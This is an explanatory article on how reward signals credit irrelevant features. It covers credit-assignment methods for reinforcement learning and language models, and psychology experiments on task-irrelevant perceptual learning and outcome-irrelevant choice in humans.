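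Walking towards the key causes the point, so a correct credit rule rewards that action. The update multiplies this credit by the same amount for the key and tile weights, so they grow together. When both reach 2, the agent takes the correct path with probability $\sigma(4)$, or 98%. If the tile then moves to the other path, the weights cancel and the probability falls to 50%, even though no action received too much credit during training.

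COCOA and the Shapley method cannot prevent this, because both have the same expected update as REINFORCE when their estimates are exact. They therefore do not change the goal of training, which is a strength, but they also preserve any leakage that remains with unlimited data. In the earlier model of a verbal tic, for example, the tic's weight grew because the tic really did covary with correct answers, and assigning credit to actions more accurately does not remove that covariance.

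Better credit assignment can still reduce leakage that comes from chance. In the lever example, an ordinary update strengthens whatever features happened to be present in lucky episodes, and exact contribution coefficients remove that noise. But the agent would have to compare the same action with and without the tile to find out whether the tile matters, and COCOA compares different actions in the same situation. Making that comparison requires new data, or a model that correctly predicts the reward in rooms the agent has never seen.

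### Trials on language models

Developers have applied several data remedies to language models. Rewriting preference pairs reduced reward models' bias toward jargon and vagueness, and adding contrasting prompts limited a behavior to the prompts where it earned reward. Causal reward models instead try to separate the factors during reward training. Published results for COCOA and Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment cover only small simulated tasks.

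Researchers have also used related credit rules to train language models. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), a model returns to an intermediate step in its reasoning, samples several continuations from there and learns from the differences in their rewards. In the paper's method, SRPO, the model chooses this step without outside supervision. SRPO consistently outperformed GRPO across the models and reasoning benchmarks tested.

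Resetting should keep a polite opening phrase from getting credit for a later calculation, because every continuation shares the same opening. A verbal tic inside the continuations can still be reinforced if it tends to appear in the correct ones.

*TRACER* (2026) addresses agents that use several tools and must decide how much of each tool's output to keep in the context. Because a whole session produces one reward, ordinary REINFORCE treats all these decisions alike. *TRACER* first divides the penalty for losing needed information equally among the active tools. A learned model then predicts how much lower the later costs would have been if the agent had kept one tool's output in full. That tool receives a second, individual credit equal to the value of the tokens saved minus this avoidable cost. If the agent nearly always shortened two tools' outputs together, the model would have little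 evidence for separating their effects, much as the delta rule could not separate the key from the tile.

Other work adapts the older ideas more directly. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) and the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) both cite a version of hindsight credit assignment for language-model agents. *Same Luck, Different Choice* also cites a method that combines bisimulation with counterfactual estimates for actions. To test whether such methods reduce spurious feature learning, researchers could plant a cue in the training prompts, as in the tool-use experiments, and compare how strongly models trained with GRPO and with the new credit rule respond to it, because a benchmark score alone would not show this.

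## Human learning about unattended and irrelevant stimuli

Rewards can also change how people perceive and choose stimuli that had nothing to do with earning those rewards. Psychologists study this in two main ways. Research on *task-irrelevant perceptual learning* tests whether people get better at seeing a stimulus that played no part in their task. Research on *outcome-irrelevant learning* tests whether people's choices depend on a feature that carries no information about reward, even after the experimenter has told them so.

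### Learning to see faint motion

In 2001, Takeo Watanabe, José Náñez and Yuka Sasaki gave people a demanding task at the centre of a screen while dots moved in the background. Only 5% of the dots moved in a consistent direction, and the rest moved at random. Participants could not detect the direction of motion this weak better than chance, before or after training. But after training, they were better at recognising the direction used in the background when 10% of the dots moved together (reviewed in Kim, Ling and colleagues, 2015, *Dual mechanisms governing reward-driven perceptual learning*).

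*Is subliminal learning really passive?* (Seitz and Watanabe, 2003) tested whether repeated exposure alone could produce this improvement. Five people saw sequences of two white letters, which they had to identify, and six black ones. Faint motion in one of four directions accompanied each letter. All four directions appeared equally often, but one always came with the white letters and the others with the black ones. Performance improved only for the direction paired with the white letters. If exposure were enough, it should have improved for all four directions, and if people had to attend to the motion, it should not have improved for any. In a control experiment, new participants only had to report the 5% of trials in which a letter appeared twice, and they learned nothing measurable about the motion.

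Seitz and Watanabe proposed that recognising a target is rewarding in itself. On their account, recognition releases chemicals such as dopamine, noradrenaline and acetylcholine widely through the brain, and these strengthen whatever the visual system is processing at that moment, including motion too faint to notice.

The experiment could not separate the effect of reward from that of the task, because the only reward was the satisfaction of recognising a letter. Seitz, Kim and Watanabe (2009), in *Rewards Evoke Learning of Unconsciously Processed Visual Stimuli in Adult Humans*, therefore removed the task and used water as the reward. As Kim and colleagues recount, participants who had gone without food and water received occasional drops while they looked at a screen. The screen also showed tilted stripes, which the researchers hid with *continuous flash suppression*, a technique in which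 changing patterns shown to one eye keep a picture shown to the other eye out of awareness. The participants nevertheless became better at discriminating the tilt that had accompanied the water. Jessup and O'Doherty (2009), in *It was nice not seeing you*, saw this as a challenge to the view that perceptual learning requires awareness and focused attention.

An experiment on nonhuman primates paired subliminal pictures of faces and bodies with electrical stimulation of the ventral tegmental area, a region that contains dopamine neurons. In the paper's summary, quoted in Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Learns From Subconscious Stimuli*, the researchers concluded that this region plays a causal role in learning about such pictures. Because the experiment manipulated the brain's reward system directly, it is stronger evidence than a human experiment in which the reward signal is only inferred.

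### Two rules for strengthening a connection

The proposed reward signal can be written as a rule for changing the connection between two neurons. Let $x_i$ be the activity of neuron $i$, $y_j$ the activity of neuron $j$, which it feeds, and $w_{ij}$ the strength of the connection between them. If $R$ is the reward signal and $\alpha$ the learning rate, the simplest version is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \alpha\, x_i\, y_j\, R$$

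The signal $R$ is the same everywhere, so only activity determines which connections change. Suppose the product $x_i y_j$ is 1 for neurons that respond to a white letter and 0.05 for those that respond to the faint motion. Each recognised letter then strengthens the motion connections a twentieth as much as the letter connections, and these small changes can add up over thousands of trials. A black letter does not strengthen the connections for the motion shown with it, because $R$ is zero then.

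Pieter Roelfsema and Arjen van Ooyen proposed a more selective model, *attention-gated reinforcement learning*. Vartak, Jeurissen and colleagues (2017), including Roelfsema, describe it in words in *The influence of attention and reward on the learning of stimulus-response associations*. When the brain selects a response, the areas that selected it send a signal back to the sensory neurons that contributed. This signal tags the connections involved, and a reward then changes only the tagged ones. A simple formula with these properties is

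$$\Delta w_{ij} = \alpha\, x_i\, y_j\, g_j\, \delta$$

Here $g_j$ is the strength of the feedback to neuron $j$, and $\delta$ is the reward prediction error, as in the delta rule. If neuron $j$ did not contribute to the response, $g_j$ is zero and the neuron's connections stay the same. Vartak and colleagues note that combining feedback with a prediction error can give the same updates as backpropagation, the method used to train artificial neural networks.

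The two rules also differ in their response to an expected reward. Kim and colleagues review two experiments relevant to this difference. In one, thirsty people passively watched three orientations of stripes that came with a liquid reward 80%, 50% or 20% of the time. The background rate of reward was 50%, so the 50% orientation did not change the chance of reward. A rule based on raw reward would still strengthen it, but a rule based on prediction errors would give it an average change of zero. People learned the 80% and 50% orientations, which fits the raw-reward rule better. Under that rule, the 20% orientation should also have strengthened, though only a quarter as much as the 80% one, but the experiment found no significant change for it.

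In the other experiment by Kim, Seitz and Watanabe (2015), people decided whether to press a key when each orientation appeared, and a press could earn the liquid. This time they learned only the 80% orientation, as expected if learning depends on prediction errors. Kim and colleagues infer that an automatic mechanism depends on a stimulus and a reward occurring together, and that a goal-directed mechanism, which depends on whether the stimulus predicts the reward, can override it. If so, a feature uncorrelated with reward can still gain strength from occurring alongside it, but mainly when people are not working out what predicts the reward.

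### Raising the reward

If a reward signal drives learning about unseen stimuli, a larger reward should produce more learning. Pascucci, Mastropasqua and Turatto (2015) tested this prediction in *Monetary Reward Modulates Task-Irrelevant Perceptual Learning for Invisible Stimuli*. Fourteen people judged small displacements of lines and dots at the centre of a screen, for 800 trials a day over three days. A correct answer earned 40 cents if the target was green and 4 cents if it was red, paid only at the end. Each colour appeared with a faint patch of stripes at its own position and angle. No participant reported noticing the patches.

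After training, the contrast that people needed to detect a patch had fallen by 7 percentage points for patches that had accompanied the 40-cent targets and by 5 for those that had accompanied the 4-cent targets. It did not change reliably for a patch that had not appeared in training. The difference between the two reductions was only modestly statistically significant ($p = 0.04$).

People also judged the 40-cent targets more precisely, so they may have been more alert when those targets appeared. In a second experiment, with 20 people, a coloured frame showed the value of each trial, and a target followed only half the time. Detection improved only for the patch that accompanied 40-cent targets, by 3 points. When the frame signalled 40 cents but no target followed, people learned nothing, which is evidence that motivation alone doesn't explain the learning.

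The 4-cent targets produced learning in the first experiment but not in the second. One reason may be that each patch appeared about 600 times in the second, compared with 1,200 in the first. Pascucci and colleagues prefer the reward explanation but acknowledge that a brief burst of alertness when a target appears could produce the same results.

### Difficult tasks and nearby distractions

*Task Attention Facilitates Learning of Task-Irrelevant Stimuli* (Huang and Watanabe, 2012) found that people learned more about background motion when the central task was harder. Eight people spent five days identifying bright letters while faint dots moved in one direction, and dim letters while the dots moved in another. Their sensitivity improved more for the direction paired with the dim letters, which were harder to identify. The difference only just reached significance on a one-sided test, so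 it needs replication. If the result holds, it is evidence against another possible explanation, that people had attention to spare and some of it reached the background, because a harder task should leave less attention to spare.

Eight other people who were asked to remember clearly visible background scenes did worse when the targets were dim. Spare attention therefore seems to help people remember visible scenes, but a shortage of it does not prevent learning about faint motion. Huang and Watanabe suggest that harder targets may cause a stronger internal reward signal.

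The signal is probably stronger in some places than in others. Nishina, Seitz and colleagues (2007), in *Effect of spatial distance to the task stimulus on task-irrelevant perceptual learning*, placed patches of stripes at various distances from the central task. People learned most about the closest patches, and the improvement shrank gradually with distance. Either the signal weakens with distance from the task, or something else that depends on location, such as attention, affects the learning.

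A later experiment poses a more serious problem for the reward explanation. In *Perceptual learning of task-irrelevant features depends on the sensory context*, Bruns and Watanabe (2019) paired one direction of faint motion with target digits and two others with distractor letters. The distractor directions differed from the target direction by 10 degrees for 14 people and by 60 degrees for another 14. After five training sessions, both groups judged the direction of stronger motion, with 10% of the dots moving together.

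The first group improved at the target direction. The second group improved instead at the two directions 60 degrees away, which had appeared only with distractors. Under the simple reward rule, both groups should have learned the target direction and not the other two.

Bruns and Watanabe point out that their central task was very easy. People identified the digits correctly about 97% of the time, whereas accuracy in this kind of letter task typically rises from about 60% to 80% during training. They suggest that the resulting reward signal was too weak to produce learning on its own, but that similar directions in the background helped it do so in the first group.

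Prediction errors may explain why the signal was weak. Someone who expects to succeed 97% of the time gets an error of only 0.03 from a success, compared with 0.4 for someone who expects to succeed 60% of the time. But failures would produce negative errors that cancel the positive ones on average, so this explanation works only if failures have less effect than successes. It also cannot explain learning at 60 degrees. Bruns and Watanabe suggest that people may have learned this unconsciously from how common the directions were, independently of reward. The evidence for an effect of context is moderate, since each group had only 14 people and the overall test across both motion strengths narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.051$).

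### Seeing a stimulus and knowing how to respond

The strongest evidence that attention is necessary comes from a different kind of task. Vartak and colleagues showed 16 people four unfamiliar icons at a time, two on each side of the screen, and a triangle pointed to the side they should attend to. On that side, one icon indicated which of two buttons to press and the other was uninformative. The unattended side also had one informative icon, which indicated the same button. Correct responses earned 10 points for some icons and none for others.

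All the participants learned the task, averaging 96.8% accuracy near the end. Vartak and colleagues then showed them the icons from one side at a time. Participants chose the right button 96% of the time for the icons they had attended to and 48.4% of the time for those they had ignored, which is no better than guessing. The ignored icons had been equally visible and had accompanied the same correct responses and rewards.

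People still learned something about the value of the ignored icons, though they did not learn which button went with them. In a later task, they saw one of the old icons and then had to decide whether it was present among several new ones. They responded faster if the icon had earned 10 points, even if they had ignored it during training. The effect was weaker for ignored icons than for attended ones.

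| Experiment | People | What it measured | Result for the unattended stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is subliminal learning really passive?* | 5 | Identifying a direction of motion | Improved if paired with targets |
| Pascucci and colleagues, first experiment | 14 | Detecting faint stripes | Improved more with higher pay |
| Huang and Watanabe, second experiment | 8 | Detecting motion | Improved more with a harder task |
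| Bruns and Watanabe | 28 | Judging a direction of motion | Depended on the other directions shown |
| Vartak and colleagues, button test | 16 | Knowing which button to press | No better than guessing |
| Vartak and colleagues, search test | 16 | Speed of visual search | Faster after high reward, but less so than for attended icons |

Becoming more sensitive to a stimulus is different from learning what to do when it appears, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Seitz and Watanabe (2008), in *Is Task-Irrelevant Learning Really Task-Irrelevant?*, tested whether the increased sensitivity leads people to learn how to respond. Over 17 training sessions, seven people watched for two numbers in a stream of letters. One direction of faint motion usually came with the same two numbers, another with varying numbers, and a third with no numbers. People could have used the first and third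 directions to help choose their responses.

Afterwards, people could recognise the direction of motion with fewer dots moving together. The share they needed had fallen by 3.8 percentage points for the direction paired with the same numbers, 4.2 for the one paired with varying numbers, and only 0.5 for the one that came with no numbers. People learned most about the only direction that did not predict the correct response. On trials that broke the usual pairings, the direction of motion had no significant effect on how well people identified the numbers. This suggests they had not learned to use it as a cue, although with seven participants the experiment could have missed a small association.

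Visibility may also matter. Vartak and colleagues' icons were easy to see, so the brain could suppress the ones people were supposed to ignore. Huang and Watanabe suggest that the brain does not suppress faint motion in this way. The attention-gated rule could explain both results if the gate $g_j$ closes only for distractors strong enough for the brain to detect. Researchers could test this by showing people the same stimulus at different levels of visibility and measuring both how well they see it and whether they learn a response to it.

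Reward does not improve every kind of incidental learning. In *No Apparent Influence of Reward upon Visual Statistical Learning*, Rogers, Friedman and Vickery (2016) showed people a stream of shapes with low and high rewards. Unknown to the participants, the shapes came in fixed groups of three. The rewards had no apparent effect on how well people later recognised the groups. A reward may make a shape more noticeable or more valuable without helping people learn what comes after it.

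### Rewarded stimuli that attract attention

A stimulus that people have learned to associate with reward can keep attracting their attention after it is no longer relevant. In 2011, Brian Anderson, Patryk Laurent and Steven Yantis called this *value-driven attentional capture*. They first rewarded people for finding targets of certain colours. In a later task where colour was irrelevant, people were slower to find the target if one of the other objects had a previously rewarded colour.

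Bourgeois, Neveu and Vuilleumier (2016), in *How Does Awareness Modulate Goal-Directed and Stimulus-Driven Shifts of Attention*, combined this type of test with rewards people could not see. They consistently paired one of several symbols with a subliminal picture of money, then made that symbol an irrelevant object in a search task. This tested whether a reward history people are unaware of can compete with both deliberate and reflexive attention.

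Attentional capture is a form of *automatic processing*, in which irrelevant information affects people even when it makes them perform worse. Attention researchers have long used this idea to explain, for example, why people are slow to name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour. A large 2026 study applied it to how people assign credit for rewards.

### Choosing by a side that does not matter

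Ben-Artzi, Pereg and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior*, preregistering their hypotheses and exclusion rules. All four used a version of the *bandit task*, named after slot machines, in which people choose between options with unknown chances of paying out.

The first experiment had 504 participants. On each trial, the computer picked two of four colours and randomly placed one on the left and the other on the right. The participant chose one and received either a gold coin, which was worth money, or a worthless black coin. Each colour's chance of producing gold changed slowly over time, so people had to keep learning. The side had no effect on the reward. The researchers told everyone this, and participants had to answer every question correctly on a quiz about the task before they could start.

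A person who followed the instructions would learn only the values of the colours. To measure departures from this, Ben-Artzi and colleagues fitted a model that also learns a value for each side. After each choice, the model updates the value $Q_f$ of the chosen colour and, separately, the value of the chosen side. With a reward $r$ of 1 for gold and 0 for black,

$$Q_f \leftarrow Q_f + \alpha\,(r - Q_f)$$

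Each feature has its own prediction error, so a colour that already predicts the reward does not block learning about the side. The model then combines the two values of an option:

$$V = \lambda\,Q_{\text{relevant}} + (1-\lambda)\,Q_{\text{irrelevant}}$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, only colour matters, and if it is 0.5, colour and side matter equally. The probability of choosing an option grows with its combined value multiplied by a parameter $\beta$, which measures how consistently the person picks the better option. Separate terms account for any tendency to repeat or switch colours and sides regardless of reward.

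Suppose all values start at zero, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and a person chooses blue on the left and gets gold. Blue and left now both have a value of 0.5. The next trial offers red on the left and green on the right. Both colors still have a value of zero, so a person with $\lambda = 1$ has no reason to prefer either option. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the left option has an advantage of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If $\beta$ is 4, the person chooses left with probability $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%.

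This effect could also be tested directly, without fitting the model. In about a sixth of trials, neither of the colours from the previous trial was on offer, so the last reward gave no information about the current choice. People were still about 4 percentage points more likely to repeat a side if it had just been rewarded. Most of the repeat rates were below 50% because people tended to switch sides whatever the outcome.

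Earlier rewards also had an effect, though a weaker one. In log odds, the effect was 0.15 for a reward on the previous trial, 0.08 for one two trials back, and 0.03 (too small to distinguish from zero) for one three trials back. A learned value would produce this decline, since each new outcome partly replaces the older ones.

The model's estimate of $\lambda$ was 0.87 for the group that received ordinary instructions, so a difference in value between the sides influenced choices about 15% as much as an equal difference between colours (0.13/0.87). People with a lower $\lambda$ chose the better colour less often and earned less money, with a correlation of 0.41 between $\lambda$ and accuracy. Relying on the side probably does reduce accuracy, because simulated players showed a similar correlation of 0.48. This makes it less likely that the correlation arose only because less capable participants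 did worse on both measures.

### Instructions and practice

Participants may have misunderstood the task. Feher da Silva and Hare had shown that confusing instructions can make people in reward-learning experiments appear to use simpler strategies than they really do, and that a clear story can prevent much of this. Ben-Artzi and colleagues therefore gave about half of the participants in the first experiment a story about a wizard who buys coloured leaves for his potions. A random wind blows the leaves to the left or right, so the wizard cares only about their colour.

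The story raised the estimate of $\lambda$ to 0.94, although the evidence for a difference between the two groups was slight. The last reward still affected which side people chose. The effect also appeared in a reanalysis of data from 50 people in an earlier study by Feher da Silva and colleagues, which used a more complex task with its own story explaining why positions were irrelevant.

People who pass the quiz know the rule but may not believe it. They might suspect that one side is luckier and test it for a while. If so, they should lose interest as they gain experience. In the second experiment, 158 people completed the story version on three consecutive days, with 200 trials a day and the same four colours throughout. They repeated the instructions and the quiz before each session.

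Practice did not reduce the effect. The estimates of $\lambda$ were 0.89, 0.88 and 0.83 on the three days, but this fall was too uncertain to interpret. Measured directly, the effect of the last reward on repeating a side showed a fairly clear increase, from 0.19 to 0.39 in log odds, or from roughly 5 to 10 percentage points if people would otherwise repeat half the time.

Part of the reason may be that the learned values of the two sides do not become equal with more trials. Because the colours' chances of paying out keep changing, a learner has to weight recent rewards heavily, so a few lucky coins can make one side look better. If each choice pays half the time and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the values of the two sides typically differ by about 0.4 in either direction, however long the person plays. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the typical difference is about 0.16. To stop choosing by side, people would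 have to give the side's value less weight by raising $\lambda$, and they did not do this over three days of practice.

### Colours and hidden choices

The side of the screen might be a special case, since people often have good reasons to remember where they found a reward. In their third experiment, Ben-Artzi and colleagues made location relevant and colour irrelevant. The screen had four positions with different chances of reward, and on each trial two non-green leaves, such as one orange and one blue, marked the available positions. The 195 participants had to look at the colours to see where they could choose, but only the position affected the reward.

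Colour had a larger effect than side. When both available positions differed from those on the previous trial, people chose the same colour again 61% of the time after a reward and 47% of the time after no reward. The estimate of $\lambda$ was 0.59, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.38 to 0.78.

Another objection is that people might not have been crediting their choices at all. In the first three experiments, the chosen option stayed on the screen while the coin appeared. Seeing orange next to a gold coin could make orange attractive even if the person had not chosen it, much as a bell became attractive to Pavlov's dogs after they heard it with food. Psychologists call such a link *Pavlovian*, to distinguish it from learning about one's own actions.

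The fourth experiment removed this pairing by hiding both options before the coin appeared. One version, with 129 people, made side irrelevant, and the other, with 190, made colour irrelevant. The effects remained in both.

| Experiment | People | Irrelevant feature | Estimate of $\lambda$ | Repeated feature after reward | Repeated feature after no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ordinary instructions | 250 | Side | 0.87 | 48% | 43% |
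| 1, story | 254 | Side | 0.94 | 47% | 44% |
| 3 | 195 | Colour | 0.59 | 61% | 47% |
| 4A, choice hidden | 129 | Side | 0.88 | 50% | 44% |
| 4B, choice hidden | 190 | Colour | 0.78 | 60% | 48% |

For comparison, when a colour was relevant and available again in experiment 4A, people repeated it 75% of the time after a reward and 42% after no reward. They had learned the relevant feature well, and the irrelevant one influenced them much less.

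Hiding the options makes a purely Pavlovian explanation unlikely, but people could still remember what they had chosen half a second earlier. Ben-Artzi and colleagues therefore conclude only that Pavlovian learning is not the sole cause. They also cannot tell whether people valued the left side or the left key, because choosing an option on the left always meant pressing the same key.

A simulation ruled out careless responding more convincingly. It included 200 players who ignored the irrelevant feature and chose at random on a third of trials. These simulated players showed no tendency to repeat a rewarded side, and the model correctly estimated their $\lambda$ as 1. Among real participants, those who chose more randomly showed a slightly smaller effect of the last reward.

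These results fit the attention-gated rule surprisingly well. People used the irrelevant features to carry out their choices, because they had to find the option's side to press the right key or use colour to see which positions were available. Feedback from the chosen response would therefore tag those features, and the reward would strengthen them. An earlier experiment by Rmus, Zou and Collins found no such interference from an irrelevant colour, but its participants could choose without attending to colour. To test this explanation, researchers would have to vary separately whether people need a feature to respond and whether it predicts reward, and Ben-Artzi and colleagues recommend such experiments.

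### Working memory

The irrelevant feature influenced some people much more than others, and this difference was moderately stable from day to day. Ben-Artzi and colleagues suspected that *working memory*, the ability to hold information in mind briefly, might help people follow the rule that only one feature matters.

They measured it with a separate task in the first two experiments. People saw four or eight coloured squares for a fifth of a second, waited 0.9 seconds, and then judged whether a single square had the same colour as before. Capacity was calculated from their accuracy:

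$$K = \text{number of squares} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$$

Someone who guesses is right half the time and gets a capacity of zero. Someone who is right 90% of the time with four squares gets 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. The final score was the average of the capacities for four and eight squares.

People with higher capacity relied less on the side. The association between capacity and $\lambda$ was 0.25 among 453 people in the first experiment and 0.38 among 135 in the second. It remained after the researchers controlled for how randomly people chose and how accurate they were in the bandit task, so it was not just due to some people making less effort in both tasks. The same laboratory had reported a similar link in 2022.

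The association does not show that working memory reduces the effect, because working memory also correlates with general intelligence. A better test would occupy people's working memory during the bandit task, for instance by having them remember a list of digits, and check whether they rely more on the side.

It is also unclear whether people with a high capacity avoid learning the values of the sides or learn them and then ignore them. The model cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it uses the same learning rate for both features and $\lambda$ affects only how much each value counts in a choice.

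Learning the value of an irrelevant feature but ignoring it when choosing could be better than never learning it. Ben-Artzi and colleagues give the example of someone picking apples who correctly ignores the shape of the leaves. If a disease later makes leaf shape a sign of bad fruit, someone who has kept track of it can notice the change sooner. Alternatively, people may be able to suppress the irrelevant values but not find it worth the effort for the small amount of money at stake. Increasing the money people lose by choosing by side would test this, and secretly making one side more rewarding partway through would show whether the people who had relied most on side were also the first to notice.
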